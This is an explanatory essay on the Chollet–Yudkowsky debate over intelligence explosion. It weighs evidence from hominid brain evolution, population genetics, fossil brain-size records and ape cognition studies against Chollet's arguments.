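# Hominid evolution as evidence against Chollet's "The impossibility of intelligence explosion"

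## Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines able to design better machines soon far surpass human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against it called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing proponent of the idea, replied that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues partly from human evolution. Humans are close relatives of chimpanzees but vastly outperform them, and the brains of hominids (Yudkowsky's word for the human line since its split from chimpanzees;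 biologists now say hominins) grew over millions of years. These facts count more against some of Chollet's claims than others.

### Good's idea

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This loop, in which a system's gains in ability go into producing further gains, is called recursive self-improvement. It is now also a practical concern. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to automate AI research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that skill at automatically checkable tasks such as coding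 also provides everything else that self-improvement needs.

A loop of this kind need not explode. Yudkowsky (2013) made this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, four years before the exchange with Chollet, with an analogy to nuclear fission. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. The first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number would be for a system that uses cognitive work to improve itself, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

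Suppose a gain in ability of size *g* produces a further gain of *kg*, which produces one of *k*²*g*, and so on, with every round taking the same time. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2*g*. If *k* is 1, each round adds another *g* and ability grows linearly with time. If *k* is 1.5, ten rounds yield about 113*g* and the pace is still rising. The system improves itself recursively in all three cases, but growth accelerates only when *k* is above 1, and Yudkowsky uses the word "explosion" only for values well above 1. In these terms, Chollet claims that *k* does not stay above 1 in real systems.

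### Chollet's case

Yudkowsky goes through the essay passage by passage. The outline of Chollet's case below draws on the passages Yudkowsky quotes and on some longer ones that another critic, Flo Crivello, quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

Chollet begins by arguing that every intelligent system we know is a specialist. Humans are good at the problem of being human, and octopuses at the problem of being octopuses. He thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion instead picture a "brain in jar" that could be made smarter without changing anything around it. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is innately set up for grasping hands and for eyes on a moving head. He also writes that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that tuning an agent's brain cannot raise its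 intelligence at will, just as speeding up a conveyor belt does not raise the output of a whole factory. Mind, body and environment have to develop together. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) later formalized Chollet's idea, defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills over a stated scope of tasks.

Chollet next cites the lives of very gifted people. If the brain were the deciding factor, he argues, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would end up running the world. Most do neither, and Chollet infers that their circumstances hold them back. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. In a 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he gave the example of Einstein, a genius who met a big problem at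 the right time and might otherwise have stayed a patent clerk.

On this view, most of what circumstances supply is civilisation. Human problem-solving ability resides in books, computers, mathematics and institutions far more than in any one brain. Chollet observes that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself, but says civilisation as a whole may. He expects civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, though he denies that this AI could then build something greater than itself on its own, "no more than any of us can".

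Chollet's last argument is that when one part of a system with many interdependent parts improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and as scientific knowledge grows, researchers must train for longer and in narrower fields. Chollet points out that self-improving systems already surround us, such as robots that build better robots and investors who reinvest their profits, and he sees no explosion in any of them. He considers science the nearest thing to a self-improving AI, and says it advances at a steady pace. He concludes that in practice such systems cannot sustain exponential progress, and instead improve linearly or along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off.

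### What Yudkowsky set out to do

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky says he is only examining whether Chollet's particular arguments are valid, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. An argument that an explosion is impossible can be bad even if its conclusion is true. It would be unfair to fault Yudkowsky for not proving that an explosion will happen, and equally wrong to count every refuted premise of Chollet's as a point in favour of one.

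Yudkowsky also shifts the question somewhat. In 1998 he coined the term "seed AI" for the system that would start the self-improvement loop. By 2017 he preferred to ask about "capability gain", meaning how a cognitive system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Self-improvement is one of several contributors to that growth.

Yudkowsky's reply uses evolution in two ways, mostly as a counterexample. He models it on the standard retort to people who use Gödel's theorem to argue that machines can never have general intelligence, which is to ask why the same argument does not rule out general intelligence in humans. He likewise asks why Chollet's premises do not rule out humans far outperforming chimpanzees. In one paragraph, he also infers from the growth of hominid brains that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing marginal returns, and he refers readers to his 2013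 paper for the reasoning. This inference depends on a good deal of population genetics, and it could be wrong without weakening the counterexample, which depends only on the gap between the two species.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Each use of the counterexample involves checking whether one of Chollet's premises holds for chimpanzees as well as it does for humans. If it does, and humans are still far more capable, the premise cannot show that no mind greatly exceeds another.

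**Environment.** A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body, its upbringing and its surroundings. Yudkowsky replies, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." He imagines a sceptical ape asking why anyone would postulate a "superchimp" whose economy could outgrow the available supply of chimp food. He adds that dependence on an environment comes in degrees. People can function on the Moon, though natural selection never prepared them for it, because past experience is still a guide to the future there, and that matters most for learning. He also argues that an AI might need only a little experience to master a new body, and that it would hardly matter if learning to be an octopus took three days.

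This refutes the idea that a mind bound to its situation cannot be much more capable than another. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's claim that mind, body and environment must develop together, because human evolution seems to fit that claim. Hands, speech and tools changed along with brains. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that this joint development could raise capability far beyond a chimpanzee's, but not that improving the brain alone would have had the same effect.

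Chollet also supports the premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. But that average gives full weight to worlds with no patterns, and our world has patterns. Someone who considered every sequence of coin flips equally likely would still put the next flip at 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), does much better with any biased coin and not much worse with a fair one. Humans are more general still, because they also notice repeating patterns that the rule misses. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is otherwise sceptical about how close current systems are to general intelligence, likewise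 interprets the theorem as leaving room for intelligence in worlds with regularities.

**Communication between parts of the brain.** If smarter parts are harder to coordinate, Yudkowsky asks, why doesn't this prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimps? Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains and evidently handle whatever extra coordination that requires. The counterexample is clearest here because the obstacle and the evidence that evolution overcame it are both inside the brain.

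But coordination can get harder as size increases. It might have been easy between the chimpanzee level and ours and become prohibitively hard just beyond it, and the existence of the gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't rule that out. Yudkowsky brings in the estimate from brain growth at this point in his reply, and adds that human brains are not the only possible hardware for thinking. Chollet suggests that the higher rate of some mental illnesses among people with very high IQs may be a sign of strain. Yudkowsky would expect the cleverest chimpanzees to have more neurological trouble too. Any biological system operating far from its usual conditions is more likely to break down, so such problems are little evidence of where the ultimate limit lies.

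**Gifted individuals.** The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no human could walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky gives a biological reason why differences within a species are a poor guide to what another species can do. Suppose a complex mental ability needs ten genetic parts, each present in half the population. Only 1 in 1,024 individuals (½ to the tenth power) would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery therefore tends to be common to a whole species. Einstein had a very good version of the standard human brain, not one a hundred times larger or one with a new organ of thought. Whole adaptations can differ between species. A commenter in the thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* on the discussion forum LessWrong likewise thought the distance between humans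 and animals was a more relevant scale for AI than the distance between one human and another.

Chollet could retreat to the claim that, in today's environment, slightly more brainpower brings only slightly more achievement. The chimpanzee evidence doesn't refute that claim, but the claim wouldn't establish his conclusion either, because large differences in brainpower could still have large effects. Yudkowsky can easily imagine a world in which the mathematician John von Neumann is exactly as impressive as he was in ours, but a brain a hundred times the size of his, running a million times faster, accomplishes an enormous amount. The biographical evidence is also open to interpretation. Crivello draws the opposite lesson from Einstein's years in the patent office, since Einstein discovered special relativity there while plenty of physicists had more time, more books and better colleagues.

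Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero to argue that humans are not at the top of the scale. The program taught itself Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed all human players within three days. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters, so human ability is not a ceiling in Go. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most problems lack, and Yudkowsky concedes that his extension from Go to reasoning in general "could perhaps be counterargued". When Fridman raised AlphaGo in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Chollet allowed that explosive growth within "a specific vertical" was probably possible to some extent.

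### What the counterexample leaves open

We can infer very little about how fast a gap opened from the fact that it exists. If ability rises by a fixed amount *c* every million years, a gap of size *D* appears after *D*/*c* million years. Exponential growth would produce the same gap, and so would an S-shaped curve that levels off high enough. The human lead over chimpanzees is compatible with all three. Also, no hominid redesigned its own brain and then used the improved brain for the next redesign. Natural selection made the changes, so hominid evolution is not itself an instance of the loop that Good described.

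Chollet's conclusion is about pace. He expects superhuman AI but denies that it will arrive through runaway growth. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about chimpanzees, give up the premises about environment and gifted individuals, and still believe that self-improvement is linear. But a human brain in the world of apes achieved far more than a smart ape, which counts against one of Chollet's stronger claims, that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

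Chollet's best answer to Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is that humans owe their advantage to civilisation rather than to their brains. In a passage that Crivello quotes, he calls individual humans "just bipedal apes" and holds that knowledge and external systems, accumulated over thousands of years, raised us above our animal nature. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that a smart human raised in the jungle is only a hairless ape. On this account, Yudkowsky compares a chimpanzee with a human who has the benefit of a civilisation, then attributes the whole difference to the brain. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

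Yudkowsky's reply to this is less decisive than his others. He cites Kasparov versus the World, a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the lead of four chess masters. He concludes that a thousand brains together don't think a thousand times as well as one, and that a somewhat better single mind can beat a crowd. This is a fair point about how badly people pool their thinking, but it is weaker against Chollet, because Kasparov's own skill drew on what generations of earlier players had learned. A simpler objection is that chimpanzees also live in groups and have had just as long to build a civilisation. Some difference in human brains must explain why only humans did, and Chollet's answer works only if that difference is small.

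### Aaronson and Barak

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also responded during those weeks. In *Quickies*, a post on his blog, he wrote that the essay had annoyed him profoundly. He called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and its use against AI "not a promising sign", and answered the claim about gifted people with "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" His main complaint was that Chollet claimed "impossibility" but came nowhere near meeting computer science's standard for showing it. But he found "some valuable critiques" in the essay, and he thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the opposite side was just as unwarranted.

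Chollet has since conceded some of that complaint, at least in tone. The essay also circulates under a milder title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces. In the 2019 interview, he said that his argument was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he meant to question a dominant narrative. That position is easier to defend, because a single case of one mind far exceeding another would refute a proof that this can't happen but would only weaken a claim that it is unlikely.

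Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, came to the essay through Aaronson's post expecting to dislike it, but agreed with parts of it, though not with the title. He shares Chollet's doubt that intelligence by itself confers influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who did not fulfill his early promise as an adult. He also sees little use in thinking of computer systems as a new species. He disagrees with Chollet about the pace of progress. Barak argues that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He expects better tools to continue the acceleration without anyone having to simulate a population of geniuses.

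Barak's reply bears most directly of these on Chollet's conclusion, and it does not use chimpanzees as evidence. He accepts much of the view that human ability lies in shared tools and knowledge, but still concludes that growth will accelerate. If he is right about the pace of science, locating intelligence in civilisation rather than in the brain does not slow the loop, and Chollet's case for linear progress has to rest on the bottlenecks he describes.

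## What growing hominid brains show about returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky's inference from brain growth, in the MIRI reply, bears on Chollet's point about coordination. If extra brain tissue did bring increasing marginal returns, coordination problems did not stop larger brains from being an advantage at the stages between an ape's brain and ours. The returns in this argument, which Yudkowsky sets out in his 2013 paper, are in fitness, or surviving offspring. They depend on how much thinking ability a little more tissue adds and how many more offspring that ability brings.

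### Why better brains could have shrunk

According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. The body could use that energy for the gut, the muscles or the immune system instead. Yudkowsky reasons that if moving a little energy from the brain to the immune system led to more surviving offspring, natural selection would favour individuals whose bodies made that shift. The advantage would shrink as more energy moved, until a little extra energy increased fitness equally in either place. A species in rough evolutionary equilibrium should be near that balance.

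Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky describes two situations in which the brain would then shrink. An animal that already outwits the deer it hunts may gain nothing from being cleverer. Or one part of the brain may become much more efficient while another part, which scales badly, still limits the whole. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can raise total spending on lighting because people get more light for their money. He concludes that improvements in how hominid brains worked must have raised the fitness return on additional brain tissue.

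Larger brains may in turn have made such improvements more valuable. Yudkowsky points out that a $1 million innovation that improves every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. A better neural algorithm is likewise worth more in a bigger brain. He thinks this feedback may have played a significant role in hominid evolution but sees very little way to measure it.

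Yudkowsky thinks the fourfold increase in brain size shows very little about what extra tissue does when the algorithms stay the same. But he infers that becoming human did not take a hundred times as much brain, and he counts this against the view that steady gains in ability always require exponentially growing hardware. This inference is weaker than it looks, because if every gap as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans required another quadrupling, hardware would still have to grow exponentially, to 4, 16 and then 64 times the original. However, Yudkowsky has in mind a project that can buy more computers, which may be able to afford several quadruplings.

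### A worked example

These formulas are illustrative and do not come from data. Let *x* be brain size, *e* the efficiency with which brain tissue produces useful thinking, and *c* the fitness lost to feeding each unit of tissue. Suppose fitness is 2√(*ex*) − *cx*. More tissue helps as long as its marginal benefit, √(*e*/*x*), exceeds *c*, so the best size is *e*/*c*².

If *e* and *c* are both 1, the best size is 1. If *e* then rises to 4, the marginal benefit of tissue at size 1 becomes 2, which exceeds *c*, so selection favours larger brains. Growth stops at size 4, where the marginal benefit has fallen back to 1. The brain has quadrupled, as in Yudkowsky's argument, but returns still diminish with size at any given *e*. With *e* at 4, going from size 1 to size 4 only doubles the benefit, from 4 to 8. "Increasing marginal returns" can therefore only mean that tissue became more valuable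 at a given size as the algorithms improved, not that each added gram was worth more than the one before.

Halving *c* while *e* stays at 1 also quadruples the brain, but thinking becomes no more valuable. The last unit of tissue brings half the benefit it used to, and is worth having only because *c* has halved too. The quadrupling alone therefore doesn't show whether *e* rose or *c* fell.

The result also depends on how quickly the benefit flattens out as the brain grows:

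| Benefit of the brain | Best size | If efficiency quadruples | If energy cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√(*ex*) | *e*/*c*² | size quadruples | size quadruples |
| ln(*ex*) | 1/*c* | size stays the same | size doubles |
| −1/(*ex*) | 1/√(*ec*) | size halves | size grows by 41% |

More efficient brains grow if the benefit of intelligence flattens more slowly than a logarithm, and shrink if it flattens faster. So if the energy burden of brain tissue stayed the same, the growth of hominid brains rules out sharply diminishing returns but not milder ones. If that burden fell, brains could grow even in the bottom row's case, though it would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level for the brain to quadruple in size.

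### Cheaper energy

There are reasons to think that hominids did find it easier to feed a large brain. In 1995 Aiello and Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis. According to *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, the hypothesis is that a change in diet let hominids manage with a smaller gut, and the energy saved went to the brain. The evidence from other animals is mixed. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that cichlid fish with larger brains have shorter guts, but that a re-examination of Aiello and Wheeler's data did not support the hypothesis. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) studied guppies bred for large or small brains. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, but they were no more ready to feed and digested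 their food no better.

Humans also appear to have more energy available in total. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* describes measurements of energy use in people and apes who drank isotope-labelled water. Humans use the most energy for their size of any great ape. Some researchers attribute the extra energy to cooking, but the title of *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* rejects cooking as an explanation for brain growth.

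This evidence doesn't show how much easier brain tissue became to sustain, so we don't know how much of the brain's growth that change explains. Yudkowsky could answer that the extra energy was available to every organ, so if the gut shrank while the brain grew, brain tissue must have been one of the better uses for it. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the return on brain tissue held up well compared with the return on other organs, while his argument requires the return on brain tissue to have risen.

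A recent simulation partly supports him. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, modelled how females divide energy between brain, body and reproduction as they grow. In the model, a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Human-sized brains evolve if food is hard to obtain and the returns to learning diminish weakly rather than strongly, which agrees with the worked example. But selection in the model directly favours more ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, rather than larger brains. Brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with follicle number. If something similar happened in our ancestors, brain growth is a poor measure of what brain tissue was worth. The model assumes clonal reproduction, among other simplifications, so it shows only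 that this could have happened.

### How much selection it took

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of evolution, treating natural selection rather than brain tissue as the input. If each improvement to the hominid brain had been much harder to find than the last, later stages should have taken far longer than earlier ones. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained hominid, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us. He admits that a critic could call these markers arbitrary, but he thinks the combined record of brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires looks linear or moderately superlinear in time, and in any case not sublinear.

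He adds that if returns on selection diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees, for example, might have reached a simple protolanguage while hominids were slowly evolving complex syntax. By comparison, many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest. The argument depends on selection pushing chimpanzees in the same direction as hominids, which it may not have been.

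Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much selection occurred. Yudkowsky thinks selection on hominid brains almost certainly intensified, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition depended on them. If selection on brains has a strength of 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, and each unit of selection adds one unit of ability, then total ability is 1, 3 and 6. Its growth accelerates over time even though returns on selection are linear. Yudkowsky accepts that rising selection pressure could explain the apparent acceleration in this way. He also mentions a molecular estimate that genetic change in humans sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began, though much of that change may involve traits like the ability to digest milk and wheat.

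Yudkowsky thinks there is little room for selection to have risen so steeply that it hid diminishing returns, because of a result from population genetics. A new mutation that makes its carriers' fitness 1 + *s* times the average has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. If *s* is 0.03 and *N* is 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 24,000 years at 27 years per generation. If *s* is only 0.0003, the chance is 0.06% and the spread takes 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. Had the fitness gain from each new mutation fallen off steeply, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. Many mutations can spread at the same time, so these figures don't set a strict limit on the speed of evolution, but they make a steep decline hard to believe.

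The formula, however, directly limits only how far gains in *fitness* can have fallen, not gains in *ability*. Fitness depends on how an individual compares with its rivals. Suppose each new mutation adds half as much ability as the one before, but the slightly cleverer individual still wins the contest for food or mates. Every mutation could then have an *s* of 0.03 and spread as fast as the first, while the total gain in ability never reached twice the initial gain. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection can inflate fitness in this way, when everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smartest. To the extent that this happened, he says, we should expect the same improvements to do less for a machine working on protein folding, where being slightly better brings no disproportionate reward.

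How much rivalry inflated the fitness value of improvements in intelligence is an open question. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) list sexual selection and social competition among some two dozen explanations of human evolution, and they stress that many of these are compatible. In González-Forero's model, arms races between rivals do not produce stable human-sized brains because such brains need too much energy. That counts against rivalry as the whole explanation, though it could still have inflated the value of some improvements.

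### The fossil record

Palaeoanthropologists have collected much more data since 2013, and they disagree about the pace of brain growth. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) compares six models of change using skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. The model of gradual growth fitted best. Between 64% and 88% of the growth took place within lineages, depending on how finely one divides the species, and the rest came from large-brained species appearing and small-brained ones dying out. The paper measures size on a logarithmic scale, so "gradual" means growth by a roughly steady percentage, which is already faster than linear in cubic centimetres.

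Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls spanning about seven million years. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body sizes and relationships. They too found that brains grew within species, faster in later species than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, likewise found that a model with accelerating growth fitted brain size relative to body size better than models without acceleration.

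Other researchers see a more stop-and-start pattern. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 specimens. He found little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, another pause until 700,000 years ago, then growth until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a rise from about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominids to a mean of 1,499 in late Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens*, but argues that the increase was too irregular for social or other processes within species to have driven it. Ben‐Dor and Barkai think the gradual and episodic descriptions can both be right, because a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones.

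Newer data support Yudkowsky on the main point, because brain growth did not tail off as brains became larger, at least until the end of the last ice age. Growth resumed even after Gingerich's second pause, which lasted 800,000 years. But the data count against the "steady pressure from natural selection" that Yudkowsky described in his 2013 summary. Du and colleagues calculated that steady selection of a typical strength would enlarge brains by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. Brains in fossil lineages grew more slowly than that in every interval but one, so Du and colleagues infer that bursts of selection alternated with periods of stasis or random drift. Püschel and colleagues also reject a single constant pressure, and suggest that the acceleration they found fits a feedback between brain size and factors such as culture, technology or language. If selection varied this much, we cannot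 use a graph of brain size against time to work out how much improvement each unit of selection produced.

The record could also mislead because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent about the same time on every lock, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. So if evolution had to pass several very improbable "hard steps", we should expect them to be spaced roughly evenly over Earth's history, whatever their real difficulty. The interval from *Australopithecus* to humans is too short to plausibly contain a hard step. Such luck could hide the difficulty of reaching complex cells or even the first mice, but it probably does not hide much difficulty between apes and us.

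### Why growth stopped

Human brains are no longer growing, and Gingerich finds that they have shrunk slightly since the end of the Pleistocene, the epoch that closed with the last ice age. Childbirth may limit brain size, because a baby's head already passes through the birth canal with difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but not why growth stopped where it did. Some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He concludes that recent selection for larger brains has not been strong, and that returns may have levelled off. In the worked example, our ancestors may have moved from the top row of the table towards the bottom one, where a more efficient brain becomes a smaller one, so a shrinking brain need not be less intelligent.

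Even before that, larger brains were not a net advantage everywhere. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes two recent species with brains not much larger than an ape's. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres and made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres.

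Chollet could cite the levelling-off in brain size as an example of his bottlenecks, and it would be a good one if larger brains had stopped adding ability. But they may only have stopped leading to more offspring, and Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann had just one child. Differences among living people don't settle the question, because although Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that. He concludes only that a brain 25% larger does not automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large.

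### Size or algorithms

Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains lies in their algorithms. He argues that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. The figures from Du and colleagues weaken this argument. At a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years, the brain triples in size in about 1.8 million years, not much less than the roughly three million it actually took. The energy demands of a larger brain could easily account for the rest of the delay.

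Yudkowsky also says the human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, and cell counts largely support this. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that only the number is remarkable. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. But the enlargement was not perfectly even. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's.

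If brain size explains more of the human advantage than Yudkowsky thinks, that would strengthen his case for rapid growth in AI, since adding hardware is usually easier than inventing better algorithms. But neuron counts don't show how neurons work together, or how much of what a human brain can do it had to learn from other people.

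## Individual brains, culture, or a change in what evolution selected

Chollet attributes the human advantage mostly to civilisation, and Yudkowsky attributes it mostly to better brains. If most of it came from better brains, even better ones might add as much again. But if most of it came from people learning from one another, a more capable machine may have no comparable gain left to make.

### A gain that happens once

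Yudkowsky raises this objection against himself in his 2013 paper. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate much better, so judging by the Moon landing overstates what one human brain can do. He compares the problem to explaining a 20% return on a portfolio of stocks and bonds, where attributing more of the return to the stocks leaves less for the bonds. Likewise, the more of our technology we attribute to large populations or writing, the less we can attribute to brains.

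One response is that brains and communication were both necessary. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Suppose that what a species can do is the product of a brain factor and a culture factor, and that the brain factor rises tenfold and the culture factor a hundredfold. We cannot divide the resulting thousandfold increase into a share for brains and a share for culture, but we can calculate that another tenfold improvement in brains alone would increase what the species can do only tenfold.

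The objection matters for AI because language, which let knowledge accumulate, may have been a threshold that a species can cross only once. Yudkowsky also considers a threshold of generality. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number 37, and any mind past that point might be able to think about anything thinkable. He finds this version much weaker, because many people try to understand linear algebra and fail.

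On communication, he answers that we may be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might copy complete skills to one another and run thousands of copies of their best thinker. He concedes that the first 1% may bring most of the benefit. A thousand beings who share 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand perfect sharers might not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. But he cites the printing press, which came long after speech and writing yet seems to have brought larger returns than either. In a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new gains have kept coming. He is "extremely skeptical" that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the big thresholds.

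This makes it likely that further gains exist, but it doesn't show how large they are. The printing press is a single case, and Europe's population, trade and science were changing too. Yudkowsky concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a one-time threshold.

### Apes, toddlers and stone tools

Psychologists have tested whether humans are smarter than apes in general or mainly better at learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had no schooling yet. Physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that works. Social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. If humans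 are simply smarter in general, the children should have outscored the apes on both kinds of task.

In the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children outscored both chimpanzees and orangutans only on the social trials. The children got about 74% of these right, and the apes between 33% and 36%. On the physical trials, children and chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and orangutans 59%. Tomasello (2007), one of the team, explains the idea behind this research: human cognition differs because people learn from other people and their artifacts, not because they have "more individual brainpower". Herrmann and colleagues also expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, which is close to what Chollet says. But in their account the children's social skills are themselves a product of evolution, so culture depends on a difference between human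 and ape brains, though one narrower than general intelligence.

The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens matched great apes on a version of the tests. Tests that barely separate monkeys, ravens and apes may be too coarse to detect a real difference in general intelligence. The averages also hide some differences. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward, while children were better at the three tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children's matching them at two and a half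 may be a sign of a better brain. On the social tasks, the children had the advantage of an experimenter of their own species.

Archaeologists have looked for the time when our ancestors came to depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools of different ages. Their sample, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, was 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites. To estimate what an individual could achieve without inherited know-how, they used the tools of other primates, the efforts of inexperienced people making stone tools, and random flaking. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives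 the results:

| Period | Steps per tool |
|---|---|
| Estimate without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | within the 1–6 range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The dates suggest that brains began growing before culture had built up. The first period of brain growth that Gingerich found was over by 1.5 million years ago, long before tools became too complex for one person to reinvent. The next period began around the time tool complexity jumped. This would fit the feedback between brains and culture that Püschel and colleagues suggest, but the dates are too rough to show which came first.

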